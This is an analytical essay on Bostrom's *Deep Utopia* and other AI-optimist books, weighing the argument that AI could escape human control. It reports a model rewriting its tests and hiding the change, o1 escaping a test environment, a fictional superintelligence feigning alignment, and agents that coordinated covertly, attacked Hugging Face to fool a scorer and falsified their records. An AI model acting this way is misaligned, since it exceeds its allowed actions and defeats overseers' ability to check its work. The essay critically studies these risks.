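The lecturer also sets reading. In one fable, a fox and a pig try to abolish suffering in their forest and fail. In another, a rich man leaves his fortune to his space heater, and the trustees must work out how to benefit an object that has no preferences. They give the heater an AI, and it eventually becomes superintelligent. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a character's question at the end: what if the heater had asked to stay a heater? The story is a comic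 version of one of the book's hardest problems. If technology could improve people without limit, it might change them so much that it would be unclear who had benefited.

The reviewer in The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) liked the heater story best but thought Bostrom had jammed "four or perhaps five books" into one. Hammerton mostly enjoyed the playfulness but missed a proper conclusion, since a dean stops the last lecture before Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life. Alexander made the more serious complaint that none of the fables seems to take place in utopia, and he doubted that he could write a story about people there whose lives readers would recognise as happy and meaningful. Bostrom wrote some fifty pages of letters from a fox, so he could have tried to describe an ordinary day in utopia.

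### What "solved" means

Bostrom assumes that civilisation has reached technological maturity. *New Book Summary*, a reader's guide to his book, describes this as the stage at which control over nature is close to the maximum possible. A solved world also needs good government.

Even if AI solved every problem, people would not get everything they wanted. Interviewed in *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom gave the example of two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. Economic growth can never satisfy both. But neither could get ahead by working harder, because AI would do any useful work better and more cheaply.

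In what Bostrom calls a plastic world, people have "autopotency", the power to alter their own bodies, moods and desires as easily as their surroundings. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left* illustrates this with Peer, an immortal character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer grows bored and engineers new passions for himself, moving from mathematics to opera to table legs.

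Bostrom uses the character Peer to show that people could stop feeling bored even if their lives remained boring. Peer delights in making table legs, but his life still looks dull from outside. If people can change their feelings at will, feeling good is weak evidence that a life is going well.

### When even leisure needs no effort

Bostrom calls the loss of all paid work to machines "shallow redundancy". A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. Bostrom's examples in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025) were priests, prostitutes and politicians. Everyone else would need other ways to spend their time, so Bostrom wants schools and culture to teach people to enjoy art, nature, sport and conversation.

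Bostrom considers this problem "relatively superficial", and some evidence supports him. The Economist's reviewer notes that average working weeks in rich countries have fallen from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40, and that aristocrats, monks and retired people already show how to live without a job. These examples also show that living without a job depends heavily on having an income, which Bostrom takes for granted.

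"Deep redundancy" is the condition in which effort has no practical use even in people's own time. Three ordinary activities show the difference.

| Activity | Shallow redundancy | Deep redundancy | What reason is left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | People have more time for it and still need it to keep fit | Tiny robots condition the body during sleep | Enjoying the movement |
| Raising a child | Parents have more time for their children | An AI does every part of it better | The relationship |
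| Learning a language | People have more time to study, and must study to speak it | An AI edits the brain to add the language | Enjoying the study, or wanting to have done it oneself |

Exercise would be the easiest activity to give up. Someone who hates the gym and goes only for their heart would lose nothing by stopping. A keen runner could keep running, but it would no longer improve their health.

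Learning would remain necessary longest, because the technology to replace it is so hard to build. Bostrom told Bi that to add a language to someone's brain, an AI would have to read the current state of millions, billions or even trillions of synapses, the connections between brain cells. It would then have to interpret what they encode, work out how to add the language without damaging what is already there or changing the person's character, and physically alter each synapse. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this. Until then, reading and practice remain the best way to learn.

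The most disturbing claim is Bostrom's suggestion that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Cuthbertson quotes it in *AI and the meaning of life*, an article for The Independent. If Bostrom is right, the parents who cared most about their children's welfare would have a reason to leave the parenting to AI.

Bostrom replies that a relationship has value apart from the services it provides. He told Bi that if a robot secretly replaced a parent, something would be lost even if the child never noticed, because the child's relationship with that particular person would have ended. This argument is convincing for a ten-year-old but weaker for a newborn, who has barely begun a relationship with anyone and could form the first one with the AI. A parent who insisted on helping to raise the child would need to show that having a human parent is good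 for the child, or admit to putting their own wishes first.

### Five rings of defence

Bostrom defends life in a solved world with what he calls "five rings of defence": hedonic valence, experience texture, autotelic activity, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement. Alexander reads them as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas about what counts as cheating.

Hedonic valence is pleasure. Bostrom knows that readers will picture an addict on a dirty mattress, but he thinks they dismiss pleasure too quickly. He told Greenberg that pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but "might ultimately be the most important single thing". He also thinks that getting rid of suffering might be reason enough on its own to want such a world.

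Someone who finds pleasure alone empty can add experience texture, the content of an experience. People could take pleasure in beauty, in understanding a truth or in admiring goodness, and AI might enlarge their minds so that they could appreciate more. Bostrom points out that some traditional ideas of heaven promise much the same, with people contemplating God.

That life is still passive. Autotelic activity means doing something for its own sake, such as walking through a wood because one likes walking. AI cannot make the walk redundant by getting to the other side first, because the person is walking for enjoyment.

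Some people also want a goal that takes effort. They can give themselves an artificial purpose, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole using only a club. Someone in a utopia could likewise set out to climb Everest without help from AI. The philosopher John Danaher similarly argued in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that a life built around games could be a good one.

Chess is the best evidence that people can care about winning even when machines play better than they do. The Economist's reviewer notes that interest in the game has grown since IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. But chess players still have to develop their skill through practice. If anyone could buy a brain upgrade that gave them a grandmaster's ability, a tournament might mostly test who had bought the better one.

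Alexander makes the same objection about weightlifting. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after a year of perfect training, the contest would have little point. If everyone had robot bodies, the richest competitor would win. Competitors could agree to use equal bodies and ban upgrades, as sports now ban drugs, but someone would have to enforce the ban. Alexander doubts that anyone could even define an unfair advantage by then.

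Sociocultural entanglement is Bostrom's answer to people who want a purpose they did not make up. Suppose Ann wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Ann herself to do something for him. She cannot hand the task to an AI, because then she would not have done what he wanted. Traditions can work the same way, because a family that sends robots to perform its rituals has not kept up the tradition.

Alexander finds some of this "a little gimmicky". In his version, one person promises to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a reason to climb. He is right that inventing such a need just to give somebody something to do would be silly, but ordinary affection already creates many needs of this kind. Greenberg mentions a wedding speech, which can disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is. This defence is the strongest of the five because it doesn't require people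 to pretend that AI is unavailable.

Religion could give people purposes too, since a robot can't fast on someone's behalf. Alexander wonders how long that would last if a superintelligence could work out which religion, if any, was true. Someone with no unmet needs might also struggle to find anything to pray for.

### Does purpose need something at stake?

Bostrom made the case against his own view when he told Greenberg that practical needs are like an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. Without demands such as paying rent and brushing their teeth, people might turn into contented "pleasure blobs".

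1. An activity has a purpose only if something worthwhile depends on a person's doing it.
2. In a solved world, AI could achieve anything worthwhile at least as well without that person's effort.
3. Nothing worthwhile would therefore depend on what people did, so their activities would have no purpose.
4. A life without purpose lacks something important.
5. A solved world would therefore take something important from everyone who lived in it.

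Sociocultural entanglement is a direct reply to the claim that AI could achieve anything worthwhile. Some worthwhile things have to be done by a particular person. For example, AI can write a better wedding speech than the bride's sister, but the speech wouldn't be hers. A world where AI had solved every problem would therefore still contain some purposes, though probably fewer and smaller ones.

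Bostrom also accepts that people might lose some purpose and argues that other goods could make up for it. He compares the needs of the present to the sun, which hides the stars during the day. People now have to give so much attention to pain and injustice that they barely notice what he calls "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He argues that it would make sense to care more about these values if the urgent problems went away.

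Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure and beauty against lost purpose, so readers can't tell whether the exchange is a good one. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks Bostrom has in mind people much like himself, academics in rich Western countries, and has little to offer anyone who lives for honour, conquest or a great many descendants. Bostrom could reasonably refuse to help would-be conquerors, but valuing descendants is common and harmless enough to deserve an answer.

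The objection also leaves out the people who need help. A doctor's work has a purpose because patients are ill, but nobody should keep patients ill to give doctors a purpose. A child who never gets leukaemia gains far more than the oncologist loses. Much of the purpose that people would lose in a solved world depends on others' suffering in this way, and ending that suffering is worth the loss.

Danger that people choose is different, because nobody else has to suffer for it. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Alexander thinks this is the best idea in the book and regrets that Bostrom does not develop it. He asks what should happen if the injured climber changes their mind and begs for rescue. If rescuers come, the danger was never quite real, but if they refuse, a society that could save everyone lets someone die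 because of an earlier wish.

Alexander also imagines whole communities that farm by hand and go hungry if the corn fails. They raise a harder problem than the climber does, because children who grew up there would not have chosen the risk of hunger.

### Meaning, and the problem of living too long

Bostrom distinguishes meaning from purpose. A person can have a purpose for an afternoon, such as winning a game of golf, without thinking that golf gives their life meaning. He also distinguishes meaning from the feeling of it. A drug or brain implant could make anyone feel that everything was deeply significant, so the feeling doesn't show that a life has meaning.

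Bostrom works mainly from a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. As Hammerton explains it, Metz requires a meaningful life to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. A utopian whose efforts make no difference would fail that test. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good that already exists, which people could do better in utopia than they can now. On the book's page, Bostrom quotes Metz calling the book "Brilliant!"

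Bostrom then offers his own account, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Roughly, a life has meaning if it serves a purpose large enough to take up much of it and the reason for that purpose comes from beyond the person's everyday concerns. A devout person in utopia could meet both conditions without producing anything. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. The theory therefore shows that lives in utopia could have meaning on one reasonable view, but people who think meaning requires achievement can still disagree.

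A very long life may bring trouble even if it starts out meaningful. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued this in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay named after a play about Elina Makropulos, who has been 42 years old for three hundred years. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses another dose of the potion that keeps her alive. Williams argued that an endless life has one of two problems. If a person's character stays the same, they will eventually have had every experience that could matter to someone like them. If it changes enough to keep them interested, they have little reason to look forward to the later life as their own.

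The plastic world makes that dilemma harder. Peer escaped boredom by acquiring a passion for table legs, but before that he might have seen no reason to want a future spent on them.

Bostrom replies that some pleasures do not wear out. He writes that Shakespeare may have nothing new to offer after some decades of study, but the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. He told Bi that people with very long lives might save some of the world's mysteries for later, like a rare champagne. He also suggests looking for the best trajectory through life instead of the best fixed state.

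The idea of a trajectory is the best answer to Williams. A six-year-old wouldn't understand most of what interests a sixty-year-old, but nobody thinks the child should dread growing up. If each stage grows out of the one before for reasons the person accepts, they can change a great deal without being replaced by someone else. Peer's changes don't meet that condition, because he imposes each new passion on himself to escape boredom. In any case, Williams's argument applies to any endless life, including one full of real problems, and people in a solved world could presumably choose to die.

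### Does the book answer fear of AI?

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom assumes that people have escaped the danger he warned of in *Superintelligence*. He told Greenberg that three problems lie between the present and a solved world: making AI do what people want, governing how they use it, and treating digital minds well if some of them deserve moral concern. He said the book "just brackets all of that" so that he could ask what comes next, but that most people's effort should still go into getting there safely.

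The blog Bayesian Investor guesses that Bostrom wanted to calm people down, in case fear of AI led to something like the Butlerian Jihad, the war on thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Ginevra Davis's article in Arena Magazine, *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, gives this some support. It reports that Bostrom had worried in interviews about the public turning too far against AI, and that he considers permanent technological stagnation only slightly better than extinction. But Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia* says he worked on the book for six years, so he must have started well before ChatGPT and the alarm that followed.

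His stated reason is that someone in an AI laboratory, a government or some worldwide process may one day have to decide what kind of future to aim for, and should have something to read first. Others have since made similar arguments. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) adds that people who can't imagine a good future are less likely to get one.

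Hanson quotes a reviewer who thought Bostrom "smartly chose" to imagine an AI that does exactly what people ask. The choice was reasonable, because it would have been hard to examine the value of leisure while also arguing about whether anyone would survive, and Bostrom had already written a long book about that danger.

Other reviewers are less satisfied with the premise. A retrospective on Bostrom's work, published by Nothing But a Good Time, contrasts the new book with one that would "reckon with the risks", and notes that he treats upheaval in jobs and industries as minor obstacles on the way to something more important. Hanson thinks it "quite unlikely" that creatures like him would stay rich, peaceful and in full control for ages in a world of far more capable beings. Davis calls a future in which unchanged humans rule the universe "a fantasy".

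The charge of evasion is unfair to Bostrom, who says openly what he has left out. Hanson's doubt is harder to put aside, because humans would have to keep control of the machines permanently. In a deeply redundant world, nobody's labour is useful to the machines, so humans would have nothing to bargain with and would always depend on the machines' goodwill. In an interview with Wylie, Bostrom compared that world to a fully automated Disneyland, which would still need children to enjoy it. That is a good reason for a benevolent AI to keep such a world running for people, but it gives a misaligned AI no reason to care whether they are there.

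The prospect of utopia also doesn't mean that people should hurry towards it. Davis mentions, as a sign of Bostrom's enthusiasm for technology, his old estimate of the vast number of lives lost with every second's delay in settling space. But "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the paper containing that estimate, concludes that safety matters far more than speed. If a solved world would last a billion years, arriving ten years late would mean losing a hundred-millionth of it. Raising the chance of never arriving by one percentage point would lose as much, on average, as arriving ten million years late.

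That sum counts people who do not exist yet. The balance could be different for people alive now, many of whom would die during a long wait. Bostrom considers their interests in a 2026 working paper on when to build superintelligence, which Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes. In the interview *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, Steven Levy of Wired asked Bostrom what had made him more optimistic. Bostrom called himself "a fretful optimist" and said that his excitement was consistent with a real possibility of things going wrong.

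## Do the books answer the argument that AI could escape human control?

Bostrom could set the danger of misaligned AI aside in *Deep Utopia* because he had already written a book about it. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published a blunter book about the same danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Six of the nine optimist books were already out, so they could not address it. But its argument was not new, and anyone who promises that AI will do far more good than harm needs to say where that argument fails.

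### The argument in five premises

1. AI can become far more capable than people.
2. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals that its makers intended.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
4. People may not notice a fault until they can no longer correct it.
5. Developers who compete with one another have reasons to take less care.

If all five claims are true, somebody will probably build an AI that people cannot stop, but it doesn't strictly follow that everyone will die. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but disagree more about whether it would cause extinction.

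Soares defended several of these premises in an interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. He argued that a model trained on human writing could do better than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can take more understanding than writing it. For example, a nurse who notes how a patient reacted to a drug only has to look at the patient, but a model that predicts the nurse's next word has to know what the drug does. This counters one reason for thinking that models can't surpass people, but it doesn't prove that they will.

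Soares described AI as something that developers grow rather than build. They understand the process that adjusts a model's trillions of numbers, but not why the resulting numbers produce a particular reply. If the model threatens someone, no engineer can find the faulty line of code and delete it. He also mentioned users who told a model to stop rewriting the tests that checked its work. The model apologised, then rewrote them again and hid the change better.

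His example of a model overcoming obstacles comes from 2024, when OpenAI tested its o1 model on hacking. The model had to steal files from several servers, but the testers had forgotten to switch one of them on. It got out of the test environment, started the server and made it output the file. Nobody had trained it to do that, but getting more access helped with the task, as it would with many others. Avoiding shutdown also helps with many tasks, because an AI can't finish them if it is switched off.

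The fourth premise is harder to illustrate, since an AI that successfully hid a fault would leave no example. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a fictional one. In one of the scenario's endings, a superintelligence waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", gives people cures and great wealth, and later kills them because they are in its way. Pinker (2026) quotes the scenario in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* to dispute it.

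An optimist can weaken the argument considerably by refuting only one or two of these premises. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all five are true at 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 50% each, the chance would be about 3%.

### Where each book stands

In this table, a dash means that the book leaves a premise alone or barely touches it.

| Book | AI can far surpass people | Training may produce the wrong goals | AI would resist correction | People may notice too late | Competition discourages care | Passage |
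|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Impromptu* | – | – | – | – | – | Introduction, on lost jobs and made-up facts |
| *Deep Utopia* | Grants | Sets aside | Sets aside | Sets aside | Sets aside | The opening assumption that people developed superintelligence safely |
| *Co-Intelligence* | Contests | Grants | Grants | – | – | "Aligning the Alien" and "AI as Our Future" |
| *Brave New Words* | – | – | – | – | Grants | Khan's argument against slowing down |
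| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Grants | Grants | – | Grants | Grants | "Peril", and the TIME article adapted from the book |
| *Superagency* | – | – | – | Contests | Contests | "Learn as we go" in the introduction, and the argument that innovation is regulation |
| *The Next Renaissance* | Grants | Grants | – | – | – | Opening chapters, on the harms AI may cause |
| *We Are as Gods* | Grants | – | – | – | – | On AI that improves itself "beyond comprehension or control" |
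| *Co-Existence* | – | – | – | – | – | The book's website, on the "in-between years" |

Mollick contests the first premise only mildly, by calling a "machine god" less likely than slower progress. None of the nine books makes a sustained case that training reliably produces the goals developers want. Kurzweil comes closest when he hopes AI will share human values because people will have merged with it, but he also describes two ways training can go wrong.

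Hoffman and Beato dispute the most of the argument, though their views on competition are in tension. They expect companies that compete for customers to make their products safer. But according to Shortform, they also think the real risk is that democracies will withdraw from AI development and leave it to "less benevolent actors". Both views can be true if competition encourages care among companies but discourages it among rival powers. In that case, the rivalry between powers matters more for this argument, and Hoffman and Beato more or less accept the premise that it discourages care.

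### Would the replies work if the premises were true?

Hoffman proposes correcting faults as they appear. That fails if the argument's premises are true, because an AI with reasons to resist correction would behave well while people could still change it. Developers would still learn something about weaker models by releasing them early, but they can't learn from those releases when to stop.

Kurzweil's plan for people to merge with AI comes too late, because by his own predicted dates they would have to control human-level AI for several years before they could connect their brains to it.

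Mollick directs readers to more immediate harms but doesn't answer the argument that AI could escape human control. Some remedies would help with both kinds of harm, such as independent audits and laws that make companies pay for the damage their products do.

Bostrom says openly that he assumes people will succeed in controlling AI. Diamandis, Kotler and Kass mostly make the same assumption without stating it. They mention that AI could escape control, then describe its benefits. Their readers are therefore worse informed than Bostrom's, who at least know what he has left out.

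Khan and Hoffman both warn that rivals will not stop, and this is the strongest of the books' arguments. Even if no winner of the race could control the result, one country's restraint would achieve little if another carried on. That is a reason to seek an agreement that both sides can check. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle.

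Yudkowsky and Soares want much more than this. They would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Developers now use tens of thousands to train a leading model. Asterisk reports that more mainstream safety organisations think that governments could not implement such a policy and that it would wreck the world economy. A reader can therefore accept all five premises and still reject the book's remedy.

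None of the authors' replies would keep people safe if the argument's premises were true. The optimists' case therefore depends on at least one premise being false, so evidence about how models behave matters a great deal.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, using some tasks that were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week and organised projects to cheat on the test. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assignment.

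Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers themselves, but they wrongly expected an automatic scorer to disqualify any agent that got an answer improperly. Most of those that joined the attack did so mainly to get information about the scorer so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Their recorded reasoning shows that they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

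This is strong evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended, since OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill but they pursued a pass mark. It also supports the premise about resources and correction, because even the ordinary goal of passing a test gave the agents reasons to recruit help, gain access to other computers and interfere with the records that people might use to check on them.

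The evidence is more mixed on whether people would notice in time. People did notice in this case, but the agents were trying to fool a program. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That is reassuring about these agents' aims, but much less so about what people could detect if later agents tried to hide from them.

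The incident also fell well short of a takeover. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems, so the company could still switch them off. Before the incident, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. To do that, an AI would need to be much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

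Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, is far more alarmed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She compares the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing its own test. To her, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" from that cheating to a full takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she fears that the next group will hide its activity better. Her 50% is an impression, since nobody knows how to measure the distance. People should be able to check at least part of her forecast about hidden operations by early 2027, although a well-hidden operation could go undetected.

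The investigation had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and relied on AI models that METR calls "often-unreliable" to read most of the records. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader complains that the investigators could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Another points out that roughly a third of the tasks were impossible, and an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. This made the test unusually likely to produce the behaviour, so it is not a sound basis for estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

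The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, blames OpenAI for the break-in. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that basic engineering practices could have prevented it, and that talk of machines with intentions lets the company avoid responsibility. She is right that OpenAI should have isolated the agents properly. But that doesn't explain why so many of them broke the rules once they could, and if the premise about competition is right, we should expect companies to neglect basic precautions.

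### Kaplan's reply

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and earned a doctorate in AI in 1979, gives a more direct answer than any of the nine books. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, October 2026), he calls the idea of AI rising up to eliminate humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He wants the public to focus on near-term risks such as cyberattacks, and on who is liable when a product does harm. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but says agents are different.

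Kaplan had discussed the Hugging Face attack in July, in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He argued that computers have no goals apart from their instructions. OpenAI had turned off safeguards and told its AI to look for ways to break into systems, and the AI did so. It then "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results" rather than running away. Because "there is no 'them'", he wrote, the blame lies with people if someone uses AI to kill.

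He published this the day after the news broke, more than a month before METR's report, and part of it now looks wrong. The agents attacked an outside company while recognising that this was not their task, and then falsified records, so they were not dutifully reporting their results. Kaplan is still right that they showed no sign of wanting freedom for its own sake. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require that desire, because an AI whose only goal is to pass a test can be dangerous if it is capable enough and people are in the way.

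Kaplan also says that an AI that fails to carry out its user's intentions has a "bug", which is quite different from having its own goals. This is mostly a disagreement about words. Safety-side critics fear a fault that makes a very capable system work hard at the wrong thing, and calling that fault a bug doesn't make it easier to fix.

He is more interesting on self-improvement, which he thinks must reach a limit. A web browser that takes ten seconds to load a page might improve to one second and then to a tenth, but it can never load the page before the user asks. That is true, but the browser becomes a hundred times faster before it gets near the limit. To reassure anyone about AI, he would need to show that the limit is close to human ability.

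Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, also challenge the premise about capability. They call claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious and consider the reckless expansion of computing a bigger threat. But Todd compared forecasts with results and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress, which is a reason to be cautious about any argument that AI will stay well short of human ability.

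### Are trained models easy to steer?

In their November 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best technical case against the premise about goals. They argued that developers have far more power over an AI than anyone has over a person. A developer can inspect and change every number in the model, run it through the same situation thousands of times, and reward or discourage whatever it does. If part of the network were used for a secret plan, training would tend to repurpose that part for the task. They also expected models to learn human values before becoming capable enough to be dangerous, because human writing is full of those values. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

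Much of this has held up. Models now follow complicated instructions well, and most of the time they do what their users want. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as though developers had hardly any influence over how a model turns out, which is hard to reconcile with how useful the models are.

But training steers a model towards what developers reward, which can differ from what they want. If a model passes a test by cheating and the developer doesn't notice, training makes the cheating more likely. Better steering would only reinforce the cheating more efficiently. Belrose and Pope's argument is therefore good evidence that developers can shape a model's behaviour where they can judge it accurately. It is weaker where the work is too long or difficult for a person to check, and developers are now giving agents more and more such work.

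### What does a year's delay cost?

Someone who takes the five premises seriously might still want to continue developing AI, because people will also die if we wait. Kurzweil gave a similar reason for not signing the 2023 pause letter, saying that a pause would delay work in medicine.

About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. A year's delay would then cost the lives of 0.75% of the present population. It would save lives on average only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of those who died during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

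The first assumption is very generous to AI. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the delay would need to cut the risk by only half as much to be worthwhile.

The threshold also falls if one counts people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all their lives, while a short delay would leave most of them only slightly worse off. If the delay leaves them no worse off, and each counts as much as a person alive today, the thresholds are as follows.

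| Future people counted | Time to reach that number at today's birth rate | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.75 percentage points |
| As many as are alive now | About 60 years | 0.375 points |
| 9 times as many | About 560 years | 0.075 points |
| 99 times as many | About 6,000 years | 0.0075 points |

In the last row, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one chance in 13,000. Bostrom used the same logic in his older paper on settling space, where he put safety far ahead of speed.

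Waiting still carries a risk for future generations, because something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. If pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and AI could remove it, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points to make up for this. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these two kinds of risk and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

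### Bostrom's paper on timing

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, an average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

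At a risk of 90%, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140, but everyone would have a 90% chance of dying immediately. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and losing it, and his later models allow for this. The highest acceptable risk also depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, that risk would be 33%. At a risk of 99%, in line with the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, life expectancy would fall from 40 years to 14, so even Bostrom's model would count against launching.

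He then asks how long to wait if safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. He finds that a long wait makes sense only when the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate pace, because researchers soon finish their work if it falls very fast, and waiting gains little if it hardly falls. In most other cases, he finds the best delay is short.

That result depends partly on the death rate Bostrom assumes. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times today's 0.75%. This rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it overstates how many people would die in the next few years, because most people alive are far from old age. His formula gives a very different answer with today's rate.

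| Risk today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait at 2.5% | Best wait at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |

On the third row, the first year of research cuts the risk by two percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, deaths during that year roughly cancel the gain. At today's death rate they offset only 0.6 points of it, so it is worth waiting until the risk has fallen to about 6%. The last column is somewhat too high for the longest waits, because the people alive now will die at a faster rate as they age. But for the pauses of a few months or years that people are debating, Bostrom's simple model makes the loss from waiting look about three times as large as it is.

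A more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from the time between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly. He therefore favours being "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many cases he would speed up development before AGI exists, and he often favours a pause of months or a few years once it is built.

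This plan requires developers to stop just when the commercial and military rewards for continuing are greatest. It also requires them to recognise that moment, although well-informed people already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push research into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

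Several readers on LessWrong objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the future. One pointed out that people alive today care about their children's lives and want the world to continue, so even a calculation based on their interests should count those wishes. The same reader added that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides for the patient without asking what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse considering only existing people as his overall view, and that he was working out its implications as one part of a more complex morality. Another reader noted that the calculation omits outcomes worse than death that AI might bring about, such as permanent servitude.

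Every calculation of this kind, including those that favour delay, also relies on guesses. Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but Axios quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Choosing a date also requires knowing how much each year of research lowers the risk, which is even harder to guess.

### What safety-side critics make of the optimists

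Critics concerned with AI safety have mostly reviewed these books separately, but they make a similar complaint about several of them. The LessWrong reviewer of *Co-Intelligence* liked the book but found Mollick's reasons for passing over the risk of human extinction unconvincing. Hibbard thought Kurzweil's 2005 book was good except on the dangers of AI. Both critics accepted much of what the author promised but objected that he had treated control of AI as a side issue, when everything else depended on it.

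The complaint is fair to most of the nine books, but not all. Kurzweil's newer book names the ways training can fail, and Bostrom told interviewers that most people's effort should go into getting to utopia safely. In these two cases, critics can reasonably object only to the conclusions.

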